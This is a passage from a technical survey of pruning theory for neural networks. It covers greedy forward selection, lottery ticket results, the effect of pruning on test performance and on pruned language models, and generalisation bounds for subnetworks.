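By induction $\|r_k\|\le k\|e\|+D\sqrt k$, and dividing by $k\sqrt2$ gives

$$\sqrt{\hat R_k}\le\sqrt{\hat R_{\text{dense}}}+\frac{D}{\sqrt{2k}} .$$

If the dense network's loss is at most $D^2/(2k)$, the subnetwork's loss is at most $2D^2/k$. A dense loss of order $1/k$ therefore implies a subnetwork loss of order $1/k$, with a larger constant.

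### The threshold grows with the square of the data set

The abstract of Wolfe and colleagues' paper describes the pre-training threshold as logarithmic in the size of the data set, and the discussion adds that the required pre-training levels off for very large data sets. The formula in Theorem 3 gives a different result. For small $x$, $-\log(1-x)$ is close to $x$, so for large $n$ the threshold is about

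$$t\approx\frac{n^2\log k}{c\,d}.$$

The number of steps is logarithmic in $k$, the size of the subnetwork, and quadratic in $n$, the size of the data set. Doubling the data set therefore quadruples the number of steps and doubles the number of passes through the data.

The table gives the threshold for images with 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and $k=200$, taking the unknown constant $c$ to be 1. It also gives the width required by $Nd>n^2$.

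| Training examples | Dense neurons required | Pre-training steps | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,276 | 6,800 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 128,000 | 680,000 | 68 |
| 50,000 | 3.2 million | 17 million | 338 |

The discussion also considers the case where $n^2$ is close to $d$, and concludes that small data sets need almost no pre-training. For images with 784 pixels, this case means a data set of about 28 images, which the theorem does not cover because it assumes more examples than pixels.

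The threshold also gives only a sufficient amount of pre-training, so it does not establish that larger data sets *need* more. Wolfe and colleagues rely on experiments for that claim. They trained two-layer networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using between 1,000 and 50,000 MNIST images. Every 1,000 steps, up to 8,000, they pruned the network to 200 neurons and measured its accuracy on the training set. Subnetworks from larger data sets took more pre-training steps to reach a given accuracy, though the increase levelled off for the largest sets.

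These experiments do not test the theorem closely. The dense networks had 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 neurons, and even 20,000 neurons satisfy $Nd>n^2$ only for fewer than about 4,000 images, so only the data set with 1,000 images meets the condition. The networks also used ReLU, a different loss function, and 128 images per step. With 128 images per step, 1,000 steps make 128 passes through 1,000 images but fewer than three through 50,000, which could by itself explain why the larger data sets took more steps.

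Wolfe and colleagues also tested the condition for the $1/k^2$ rate, in a relaxed form that only requires some weighted average of the neurons to classify every training example correctly. This time the networks were wide enough for the theorem, with up to 32,000 neurons for 5,000 images. Ye and colleagues' theorem allows for pruning a random network, but this condition, its main assumption, did not hold before training in any case tested. It first held after one or two passes through the data on MNIST, and after four to ten on CIFAR10.

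### Two incompatible scalings

Even with enough width and pre-training, the convergence theorem and the pruning bound are hard to combine. The pruning bound treats the network as an *average* of neurons and is useful only if $D$ stays moderate. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem, the network is a *sum* of neurons with fixed output weights of $\pm1/\sqrt N$ (for labels $\pm1$). Writing that sum as an average requires multiplying each neuron by $N$, which makes its output weight $\pm\sqrt N$. Two neurons with opposite signs then have outputs about $\sqrt N$ apart, so $D^2$ is of order $N$.

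For the smooth activation $\ln(1+e^t)$, $D^2$ is at least about $2.6N$ at initialisation, and training moves most neurons only slightly. The term $D^2/(2k)$ is then at least $1.3\,N/k$, which is above 1 for every subnetwork smaller than the dense network, whereas a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of only $\tfrac12$.

If each neuron's output is instead moderate, $D$ is moderate too, but the neurons must then move much further to fit the labels, which the convergence theorem does not cover. Wolfe and colleagues mention that a wider network could have a larger $D$, but treat $D$ as a constant that does not affect the threshold. The mean-field theory used by Ye and colleagues has the right scaling for the pruning bound, but does not determine how many training steps or neurons are enough.

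### Good subnetworks inside random networks

Other theorems about pruning use neither training nor labels. In 2018 Frankle and Carbin proposed the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork which, trained on its own, matches the full network's accuracy. The *strong* lottery ticket hypothesis is that some subnetwork already performs well with its random weights.

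*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the strong hypothesis. For any target ReLU network with $L$ layers and suitably bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with $2L$ layers very probably contains a subnetwork whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's for every input of length at most 1. The required width is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the dimensions of the target. The number of weights in the subnetwork is within a constant factor of the number in the target.

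To imitate one target weight, the proof selects, from many random paths, a path through a hidden neuron on which the product of the two random weights is close enough to the target weight, and deletes the neuron's other incoming weights. For a target neuron with $d$ inputs, a random path is close enough with probability of order $\varepsilon/d$, so a width well above $d/\varepsilon$ is sufficient. Pensia and colleagues later reduced the required width by adding up several random weights. Because $m$ weights have $2^m$ possible subset sums, the number of weights needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

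These results give little guidance on how to find the subnetwork. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find the best subnetwork, because one could use such a method to find the best two-layer network for any data, which is computationally hard.

The proof also relies on being able to remove individual weights. Greedy forward selection removes whole neurons, which is more useful in practice because it leaves smaller matrices that ordinary hardware can multiply faster. For random two-layer networks, Malach and colleagues show that removing neurons is about as powerful as keeping the random hidden neurons and training only their output weights, up to a polynomial difference in width.

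*Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026) compares removing whole neurons with removing individual weights on a simple target, a single ReLU neuron with $d$ inputs and no bias term. To approximate this target within error $\varepsilon$ by removing only whole neurons from a random two-layer network whose output weights are all 1, the network must start with at least order $d/\varepsilon$ neurons, unless its width is exponential in $d$. Removing individual weights requires only order $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ starting neurons. For 784 inputs, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by about 1.5.

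Matching the target by removing neurons is very hard, which can be seen by varying one input coordinate while holding the others fixed. The target's output then has a single kink, at the point where its neuron switches on, while every neuron we keep adds a kink at a random place. For the outputs to agree to within $\varepsilon$, one kink must land close to the target's, and other neurons must cancel all the rest. A new neuron is more likely to add a stray kink than to cancel one, and the kinks must match in about $d/2$ independent directions at once.

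This lower bound does not contradict the rates for greedy forward selection. Greedy selection only has to match $n$ training labels, whereas Ferré and colleagues require agreement on a whole ball of inputs. Greedy selection can also change a neuron's weight by choosing that neuron repeatedly.

### Removing weights from a trained network

The strong lottery ticket theorems find a subnetwork about as large as the target network, so they do not show that a trained network can be made smaller. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) proves that if some layers of a given trained network are wide enough, one can remove a fixed fraction of the weights in those layers while barely changing the output.

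Their method goes through a layer's weights one at a time. It replaces a weight $w$ by $w/p$ with probability $p$ and by 0 otherwise, so that the average is still $w$ and the first-order effect on the loss cancels. At each step it picks the weight for which this replacement changes the loss least on average. About a fraction $p$ of the weights in the layer survive. If $\xi$ is the chosen accuracy and no layer has a spectral norm above $c_1$, the average squared difference between the outputs of the original and pruned networks is at most

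$$c_1^{2L}(1+\xi)^L\,\xi .$$

The factor $c_1^{2L}$ can be very large. El Cheairi and colleagues measured $c_1\approx5.5$ in the fully connected layers of TinyBERT, a small language model, which gives a factor of about 28,000 for three layers. The width conditions also require, in the simplest case, that a layer have far more inputs than outputs. For $p=\tfrac12$ and the constants measured in TinyBERT, the ratio of inputs to outputs must be at least about 2,600 divided by a constant that depends on $\xi$ and that the theorem does not specify. The pruned network also has an extra operation that limits the size of some layers' outputs, so it is not strictly a subnetwork.

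This result and the strong lottery ticket theorems prove that a pruned network can be close to a given function, whether or not that function predicts well. Malach and colleagues' subnetwork is close to its target on new inputs as well as training inputs, so it has a low test loss if the target does, but it matches a target that has memorised random labels just as closely. El Cheairi and colleagues prove that some pruned network is close to the given function on average over any chosen input distribution, including that of new data, but their method needs that distribution to find the network. If the method is run on the training set, it guarantees closeness only on the training inputs.

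## How pruning changes test performance

Pruning can leave a network's test performance unchanged, improve it or reduce it to the level of guessing, and a low training loss does not show which has happened. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* that, for networks with the same architecture, data distribution and training algorithm, mild random pruning keeps the test loss low, while much heavier pruning raises it to around the level of guessing. They also prove that gradient descent brings the training loss close to zero in both cases.

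### Two theorems about random pruning

They use Cao and colleagues' two-patch model of signal and noise, extended to $K$ classes. The signal for class $j$ is a fixed number $\mu$ in coordinate $j$ of its patch and zero elsewhere, while the noise fills all $d$ coordinates of the other patch. The network has a separate group of $m$ neurons for each class, so $N=Km$ neurons in total, and the score for a class is the sum of its group's outputs.

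Before training, a random mask keeps each input weight with probability $p$ and fixes the others at zero. Gradient descent then trains the remaining weights. The theorems require $d$ to be very large, $n$ and $m$ to grow only as powers of $\log d$, and the signal to be longer than the noise by a factor of order $\log d$.

If $p$ is at least of order $(\log d)/m$, then with high probability gradient descent reaches a training loss of at most $\varepsilon$, and

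$$\text{test loss}\le O(K\varepsilon)+e^{-n^2/p}.$$

If instead $p$ is of order $1/(N\log d)$, gradient descent still reaches a training loss of at most $\varepsilon$, but the test loss is at least of order $\log K$. Assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of $\ln K$.

With ten classes, 100 neurons per class, $d=10^8$ and the unknown constants set to 1, the first theorem applies when the mask keeps at least 18% of the weights, and the second when it keeps about 0.005%. Neither covers the range in between, which spans a factor of about 3,400. Yang and colleagues list the transition between the two regimes as an open problem.

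### Why the heavily pruned network memorises noise

A neuron can detect the signal of its own class through only one of its $d$ weights, and the mask keeps that weight with probability $p$. On average, $pm$ neurons in each group still receive their signal. Under mild pruning this number is at least of order $\log d$, so every class almost certainly has some. Under heavy pruning, the average over the *whole network* is

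$$pN\approx\frac{1}{\log d},$$

or about 0.05 in the example. The probability that no neuron receives the signal of its own class is $(1-p)^N\ge1-pN$, or about 95%.

The noise survives pruning much better because it is spread over all $d$ coordinates. Each neuron in the example still has about 5,400 weights. Random vectors with that many entries are nearly perpendicular, so a neuron can respond strongly to the noise in one training example and hardly at all to the noise in the others. Gradient descent can therefore fit every training label by memorising noise.

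On a new example, memorised noise is almost no help. The proof shows that the score of the correct class is then at most 1, except with probability $1/d$. The other scores cannot be negative, so the loss is at least

$$\ln\Big(1+\frac{K-1}{e}\Big).$$

For ten classes this is 1.46, compared with 2.30 for guessing. A high loss does not imply a high error rate, because a network that gave the correct class a score of 1 and every other class 0 would have a loss of 1.46 and make no mistakes.

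But if the mask removes *every* weight on the $K$ signal coordinates, the network's output depends only on the noise, which is independent of the label, and the error rate is exactly $1-1/K$. The mask does this with probability at least $1-K/\log d$, up to constants, so it is likely when there are few classes relative to $\log d$. The network's output is then unrelated to the label, much as it is with coin-flip labels, but here because pruning has removed the connection.

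### Does mild pruning help?

Mild pruning does little harm in this model because the neurons that start with the best match to the signal grow fastest and dominate the output. The best match among $pm$ neurons is hardly worse than the best among $m$, while the match with the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt p$. If the weights stayed near their initial values, pruning would always worsen test performance, because it would reduce the network's average response to the signal by a factor of $p$ and its response to the noise by only $\sqrt p$.

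Yang and colleagues point out that their bound on the test loss improves as $p$ falls, but the improvement is negligible. With 100 training examples, the term containing $p$ is $e^{-10{,}000}$ for the dense network and $e^{-20{,}000}$ after removing half the weights. The other term, of order $K\varepsilon$, does not depend on $p$ and is far larger. The bounds are also only upper limits on the test loss. The theorem therefore proves that mild pruning is safe in this model, but not that the pruned network does better than the dense one.

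Both results rely on the assumption that each signal occupies a single coordinate. Yang and colleagues note that if the signal were spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates, random pruning would shorten signal and noise by the same factor, $\sqrt p$. Every neuron would still receive part of the signal, so neither the argument for failure nor the argument for an improvement would work. They justify the single-coordinate assumption by observing that the outputs of ReLU layers are usually sparse, so the model could describe the last layers of a deeper network.

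### The simulation and real networks

Yang and colleagues also simulated a two-class version with ordinary ReLU neurons, 100 training examples, 100 test examples, 400 numbers per patch and a width of 150. Here $p$ is the fraction of weights *removed*, but in the theorems it is the fraction *kept*.

At the lower of two noise levels, pruning up to half of the weights usually left test error about the same as the dense network's, and pruning 30% noticeably reduced it. Pruning more than half raised test error sharply, although training accuracy stayed perfect. At the higher noise level, the dense network had high test error, and mild pruning reduced it.

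The simulation reproduces the pattern in the theorems, but probably not the mechanism. With half of the weights removed, about 75 of the 150 neurons still receive the signal, so something other than complete loss of the signal must explain the rise in test error. For a network of this size, the second theorem's formula gives a kept fraction of about 0.1%, compared with 50% in the simulation. The simulation's noise is also at least ten times as long as the signal, while the theorems assume that the signal is longer.

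In the experiments on real images, networks were pruned before training, both at random and with a method based on weight size. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons kept about the same test accuracy on MNIST as its dense version with up to 79% of its weights removed. For VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, accuracy held with up to 36% removed.

### A good mask reduces the number of examples needed

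A random mask can remove weights that the network needs. In *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) study a mask that is known to keep them all. They assume that the labels come from an unknown two-layer ReLU network in which each neuron uses only some of the $d$ inputs. The network being trained has the same number of neurons, $N$, and its mask includes every connection in the unknown network, possibly along with extra ones.

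Let $r$ be the average number of weights that the mask keeps per neuron. For Gaussian inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with momentum recovers the unknown weights, up to the level of the label noise, from a number of examples of order

$$N^6\,r,$$

ignoring logarithms. Earlier results for dense networks had $d$ in place of $r$, so keeping 20 of 100 weights per neuron cuts the requirement to about a fifth.

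Recovering the weights $W^*$ of the unknown network gives low test loss directly. The output is an average over neurons, and the ReLU never increases differences, so for standard Gaussian inputs

$$\mathbb E\,|f(x)-f^*(x)|^2\le\frac{\|W-W^*\|_F^2}{N}.$$

This conclusion is stronger than a training-loss guarantee, but it also requires much stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that a good mask is already available and that the labels come from a network the mask can represent. It also needs a special procedure to find starting weights near the solution. The paper's appendix shows that pruning by weight size can find such a mask, given enough training examples.

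Zhang and colleagues also tried imperfect masks, on artificial data where each true neuron used 20 of 100 inputs. Test error fell as the mask kept more of the true connections. Among masks that kept the same share of true connections, test error fell as the mask removed more of the other weights. When they found the mask by repeatedly training the network and removing its smallest weights, test error fell until they had removed about 80% of the weights. Removing more than that must remove true connections, and test error became large. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some pruned networks did better than dense networks trained on more images.

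### Test accuracy after greedy forward selection

Wolfe and colleagues prove theorems only about training loss, but they also measured the test accuracy of deep networks pruned by greedy forward selection. They pruned at several points during pre-training and then trained each subnetwork further. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks trained on the full training sets. "Early" means pruning after 20,000 of 80,000 pre-training steps on CIFAR-10, and after 50 of 150 passes through the data on ImageNet. "Late" means pruning at the end of pre-training.

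| Data and network | Weights kept | Pruned early | Pruned late | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 80% | 86.71 | 91.77 | 91.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 80% | 89.79 | 94.23 | 94.18 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 80% | 70.05 | 71.53 | 71.70 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 65% | 69.23 | 71.10 | 71.70 |
| ImageNet, ResNet34 | 80% | 71.68 | 72.65 | 73.20 |
| ImageNet, ResNet34 | 65% | 69.87 | 71.33 | 73.20 |

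The subnetworks pruned late are slightly better than the dense networks on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gains of 0.33 and 0.05 points could easily be chance, since the test set has only 10,000 images. The gain was larger when Wolfe and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on only 10,000 images, with the late-pruned subnetwork reaching 86.09% and the dense network 83.13%.

These results show that light pruning followed by more training does little harm. They do not test the theorems, which concern two-layer networks without further training. The extra training may account for some of the gains.

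### Where the improvement comes from

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the effect of removing weights from that of extra training. Their pruning method removes the smallest weights, retrains the network and repeats, so heavily pruned networks get many more passes through the data. For comparison, they trained unpruned networks on the same schedule.

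On standard data sets, the dense networks with extra training did at least as well on new data as the best pruned networks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the two had indistinguishable test error as long as the pruned network kept more than 1% of its weights. The best pruned networks also had training losses no higher than those of normally trained dense networks. So in these cases pruning improved test performance because the network trained for longer, not because it had fewer weights.

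The result changed when Jin and colleagues gave a random share of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. Pruning VGG-16 to the level that worked best lowered test error by 5.2 percentage points with 15% wrong labels, 16.1 with 30% and 34.6 with 60%. Extra training of the dense network no longer matched this, and its test error was up to 34.2 points higher than the pruned network's.

The training losses suggest that the best pruned networks did better on new data because they failed to fit part of the training set. Their average loss was 1.38 to 2.97 higher on wrongly labelled images than on the others. In the dense network the difference was only 0.03 to 0.13, so that network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Narrower dense networks gave most of the benefit, with test errors at most 2.1 points higher than those of the pruned networks, so here the smaller number of weights does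 seem to matter.

When many labels are wrong, pruning methods that choose a subnetwork by its training loss may select the one that best preserves the memorised errors.

### Sparse double descent

The benefit of pruning does not grow steadily with the number of weights removed. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% to 80% wrong labels, removing a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. They found four phases:

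- With light pruning, the network behaves like the dense one.
- In the *critical phase*, test accuracy falls while training accuracy stays about the same.
- In the *sweet phase*, usually after removing more than 90% of the weights, the network can no longer fit the wrong labels and test accuracy rises well above its earlier level.
- With still more pruning, both accuracies collapse.

The same pattern appeared with pruning by weight size, by gradient or at random, and with several retraining methods. More wrong labels made the critical phase start earlier and moved the sweet phase to heavier pruning.

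Bounds that depend only on the number of weights fail to predict the critical phase. Such a bound falls throughout pruning while training accuracy hardly changes, so it predicts that test accuracy should hold or improve, but in the critical phase test accuracy gets worse. He and colleagues propose the distance of the weights from their initial values as a better measure. On MNIST, this distance peaked at about the point where test accuracy was lowest. On CIFAR the match was weaker, with no clear peak in the critical phase. They have no proof that this distance controls the test error of a pruned network.

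He and colleagues rarely saw double descent without wrong labels. It also largely disappeared when they used the best test accuracy reached during training instead of the final accuracy. Stopping early may therefore avoid most of the drop in accuracy, but choosing when to stop requires held-out data.

### Which examples pruned networks get wrong

Test loss is an average, so it can change little even when performance on some kinds of input changes a lot. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet networks at each of several levels of pruning. They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the average.

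| Weights removed | Test accuracy | Classes with an unusual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

A test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, so the 68 flagged at 30% pruning mean little. The later figures are far above chance. Some of the flagged classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

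Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the dense ones. At 90% pruning, the predictions differed on about 10% of the test images. These images were already hard for the dense networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others.

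Some of the changed predictions therefore concern images with no clear right answer. But pruned networks also lost more accuracy than dense ones on images with added blur, noise or fog. A bound on average test loss would not reveal either effect, because it averages over all kinds of image and applies only to new images from the training distribution.

### Pruned language models

For language models, the usual check after pruning is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, measured on text held out from training. This estimates test loss, so a pruned model that keeps its perplexity but fails at tasks does not have a large generalisation gap in the usual sense. The average loss per token on the held-out text is a poor measure of performance on those tasks.

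*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of pruning that improves perplexity but lowers accuracy. Removing 10% of the weights of Mistral-7B-Instruct with Wanda, a common pruning method, slightly improved perplexity, from 6.20 to 5.83, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 55.2% to 34.0%. The test used only 128 questions per task, but a drop of 21 points is too large to be sampling error. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20% of the weights removed, the paper's own method had worse perplexity than Wanda (9.57 against 8.70) but better accuracy on the same questions (70.8% against 43.9%).

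*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, showed significant losses on factual knowledge tasks after removing 25–30% of the weights, with a negligible rise in perplexity.

Tasks with long answers are especially sensitive to pruning, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens and one serious mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake rises from 0.01% to 0.1% per token, the average loss can rise by as little as about 0.001, but the chance of a correct solution falls from 90% to 37%. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), removing 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 87.64% to 28.05%, while recall of facts declined more gradually.

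Pruned models sometimes fail because they never finish an answer, rather than because their reasoning is wrong. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) looked at mathematics problems that the dense models had solved. As pruning increased from 50% to 60%, the share of answers that never finished rose sharply, while the share that finished with a wrong answer hardly changed. Some models reached the right answer and then kept going. Allowing four times as many tokens reduced unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model at 50% pruning, but accuracy barely improved.

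Perplexity is still informative in many cases. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) compares six methods that remove two of every four weights from Llama 3.1, and the methods rank in the same order by perplexity as by average task accuracy. Removing half of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 5.84 to 8.76 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.29% to 49.68%. The evidence that perplexity and accuracy disagree in reasoning models is uneven. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports two models in which the pruning rule with lower accuracy had slightly better perplexity, but describes one of those accuracy differences as unresolved because it varied so much between runs.

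The text used to decide which weights to remove can matter as much as how many are removed. *From Local to Global* (2025) reports that a version of the Wanda pruning method guided by general web text reduced a reasoning model to 0% accuracy after removing 20% of its structure. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) instead removed weights so as to preserve the models' behaviour on their own step-by-step reasoning. With half their weights removed, the models kept up to 95% of their original accuracy on mathematics and coding.

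## Combining a training-loss guarantee with a generalisation bound for a subnetwork

Greedy forward selection comes with a training-loss guarantee, and several generalisation bounds hold for any network, whatever procedure produced it. The natural way to get a guarantee for new data is to add the two:

$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\text{guaranteed training loss}+\text{bound on the gap}.$$

The first term falls roughly as $1/k$ as the subnetwork grows. The second term usually rises, because there are more subnetworks with 300 neurons than with 200. The size of the second term depends mainly on whether the same examples were used to train the neurons and to select them.

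### Selecting from neurons fixed in advance

The easy case needs only the finite-class bound, and the calculation does not come from a published paper. Suppose someone fixes the dense network before drawing the $n$ examples used for selection. Each step picks one of $N$ neurons, so $k$ steps can produce at most $N^k$ subnetworks, all fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in error rate is therefore at most

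$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The largest MNIST experiment of Wolfe and colleagues used $N=20{,}000$, $k=200$ and $n=50{,}000$, for which the formula gives 0.14 at 95% confidence. Because the order of selection does not affect the subnetwork, we can count only how often each neuron appears, which lowers the value to about 0.11.

For the training error, suppose the dense network fits the selection examples exactly, with labels $\pm1$. The subnetwork's training error is then at most $D^2/k$, with $D$ the largest distance between two neurons' output vectors, as before. In the earlier example of 200 neurons with outputs between $-3$ and 3, this was 18%, so the test error is at most 32%. Minimising the sum of the two terms gives

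$$k\approx\Big(\frac{8D^4n}{\ln N}\Big)^{1/3},$$

which is about 374 neurons here, for a test error of at most 29%. At the best $k$ the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

Requiring the dense network to fit the selection examples exactly is a strong condition, because the network was not trained on them. Its loss on these examples estimates its test loss, which a theorem about its training data does not bound. The calculation shows how much is lost by selecting a subnetwork when the dense network already generalises, but it does not explain why the dense network would generalise.

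Using untrained neurons avoids this problem because they are independent of all the data. Ye and colleagues' guarantee compares the subnetwork with the best weighted average of the neurons, so the dense network need not fit well, but some weighted average must. In Wolfe and colleagues' tests, no weighted average of untrained neurons classified the training set perfectly, even on MNIST.

### The gap need not grow with the number of neurons

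The bound on the gap above grows with $k$ only because the argument counts subnetworks. A subnetwork is an average of neurons, and an average cannot correlate with random signs more strongly than the best neuron in it. The Rademacher complexity of $N$ fixed functions with outputs between $-b$ and $b$ is at most $b\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$, and the same bound holds for all their averages. For $b=3$ and the sizes above, the bound on the gap is about 0.14 for every $k$.

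This version has to use the loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as $yf(x)$ rises from 0 to 1. When the dense network fits exactly, the average training loss is at most $D/\sqrt k$, which is larger than $D^2/k$ once $k$ exceeds $D^2$. The total is 56% for 200 selections, which is worse than counting gives. For 5,000 selections it is 22%, compared with 71% from counting.

### When the same data trained the neurons

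Ordinary pruning uses the same examples to train the dense network and to select a subnetwork from it. The list of $N^k$ subnetworks therefore depends on the data, so the finite-class bound no longer applies. For example, suppose a dense network has memorised coin-flip labels and the selected subnetwork has a training error of 10%. Applying the bound to the $N^k$ subnetworks anyway would give a test error of at most 24%, but the true test error is 50%.

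One remedy is to pay for a full description of the subnetwork. Each neuron has 784 input weights and one output weight, so 200 neurons have 157,000 weights. The compression bound then allows a gap of

$$\sqrt{\frac{157{,}000\times32\times\ln2+\ln20}{2\times50{,}000}}\approx5.9$$

at 32 bits per weight, and about 2.1 at 4 bits. Even at one bit per weight it is just above 1. To get below 1, the subnetwork could have at most 5 neurons at 32 bits or 45 at 4 bits, and rounding the weights so coarsely may raise the training loss.

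The path norm gives a better answer for ReLU networks. Write the dense network as an average of neurons, and let $A$ be the largest value of $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$ among them. Any subnetwork that greedy selection can build has path norm at most $A$, even if it repeats neurons. The path-norm bound holds for all such networks at once, so it doesn't matter that the same data trained and selected the neurons. For inputs of length 1, $D$ is at most $2A$. Combining the two results gives

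$$\text{test error}\le\sqrt{2\hat R_{\text{dense}}}+\frac{2A}{\sqrt k}+\frac{4A}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

for a value of $A$ fixed in advance, or with a small extra term for one measured after training. Wolfe and colleagues list generalisation bounds for greedily selected subnetworks as an open problem, and this inequality is one. If the dense network fits exactly, $A=5$ and $k=5{,}000$, it limits the test error to 25% for 50,000 examples.

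The argument still lacks a proof that training keeps $A$ small while making $\hat R_{\text{dense}}$ small. The convergence theorem that Wolfe and colleagues use has the wrong scale for this, as it does for the $1/k$ guarantee. It puts $A$ at about $\sqrt{Nd}$, which exceeds $n$ because the theorem requires $Nd>n^2$. For a ReLU network on that scale, $4A/\sqrt n$ would be around 900 with 50,000 examples.

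### Bounds that count the remaining weights

A bound can also count the weights that survive pruning. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, prove that the gap for the margin loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac Ln\times(\text{number of nonzero weights})},$$

plus smaller terms, ignoring logarithms. The proof counts parameters at each level of sparsity and takes a union bound over the levels. It covers every network at once, so pruning may use the data in any way. For the example, with $L=2$, the main term is 2.5. It falls below 1 with 31 neurons, or with 200 neurons that keep about 125 weights each.

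They also treat weights that are small but not exactly zero. Their proof splits each weight matrix into a few large entries and many small ones, and bounds the contribution of the large entries by counting them and that of the small entries by their norm. The approach parallels Ledent and colleagues' treatment of rank, but neither bound is always better, because a diagonal matrix can have full rank with few nonzero entries, and a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column can have rank 1 with no zeros. Greedy selection removes whole neurons and leaves the others dense, so the new bound gains little beyond the benefit of having fewer neurons.

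Nong and Ledent trained networks on CIFAR10. The networks had three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers, whose widths ranged from 400 to 1,000. A penalty during training encouraged sparse weights. Ignoring logarithmic terms, their bounds were much tighter than a bound based on the total number of weights. They acknowledge that the bounds "remain vacuous at realistic scale" for large, deep networks.

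Wolfe and colleagues suggest combining their training-loss result with Li and colleagues' 2018 bound. That bound also holds however the network was trained or pruned, so no new theorem is needed. Taking 784 as the width and 200 as the rank gives almost the same number, $\sqrt{2\times784\times200/50{,}000}\approx2.5$, before constants and logarithms. A small enough Jacobian would improve this, but the limit on the Jacobian must hold for the subnetwork, whose output weights differ from the dense network's.

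With a bound of this kind, the best $k$ is of order $(n/d)^{1/3}$. Even with $D=1$ and all constants set to 1, the two terms sum to about 60% for 50,000 examples, which is worse than random guessing between two classes. Reaching 10% would take about 10 million examples.

### Magnitude pruning and Gaussian weights

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights rather than whole neurons. In *Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching*, Guha, Dubey and Huo (2023) use the compression theorem of Arora and colleagues to bound the test error after a random version of this pruning. They remove each off-diagonal weight $w$ with probability $e^{-w^2/(c\Psi)}$, where $\Psi$ is the variance of the weights and $c$ sets the strength of pruning. They then round the surviving weights and use *matrix sketching* to encode each sparse matrix as a smaller dense one.

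The proof assumes that all trained weights are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Guha and colleagues justify this with an earlier observation that histograms of trained weights look roughly Gaussian. But a histogram does not show independence, since shuffling the weights within a layer leaves the histogram unchanged and normally ruins the network. If the weights were independent Gaussian draws unrelated to the data, the network could not have learned anything.

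Even under this assumption, the main theorem covers very little pruning. It requires the margin $\gamma$ to be larger than an upper bound on how much pruning can change the output, and that upper bound contains the product of spectral norms. For Gaussian matrices, removing a share $\pi$ of the weights changes each layer by about $\pi^{3/2}$ times its spectral norm. In a five-layer ReLU network, no training example can have a large enough margin unless $\pi$ is below about 22%. At 95% confidence, $\pi$ must be below about 1%. If it is higher, every training example counts as an error in the generalisation bound.

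The sketch is also large, with at least 130 parameters for each surviving weight of a 784-by-784 matrix, ignoring constants. Recording which tenth of the weights survived would instead add only about 3.3 to $\ln|H|$ per surviving weight.

Guha and colleagues compared their bound with earlier norm bounds on five-layer networks. The closest, from Bartlett and colleagues, was at least $10^3$ times larger than theirs on MNIST and $10^7$ times larger on CIFAR10. They say that their bound is still vacuous. They also give a bound for iterative pruning, but base it on a theorem by Malach and colleagues, which proves that a good subnetwork exists in a random network but does not show that iterative pruning finds it.

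### Using the distance from the initial weights

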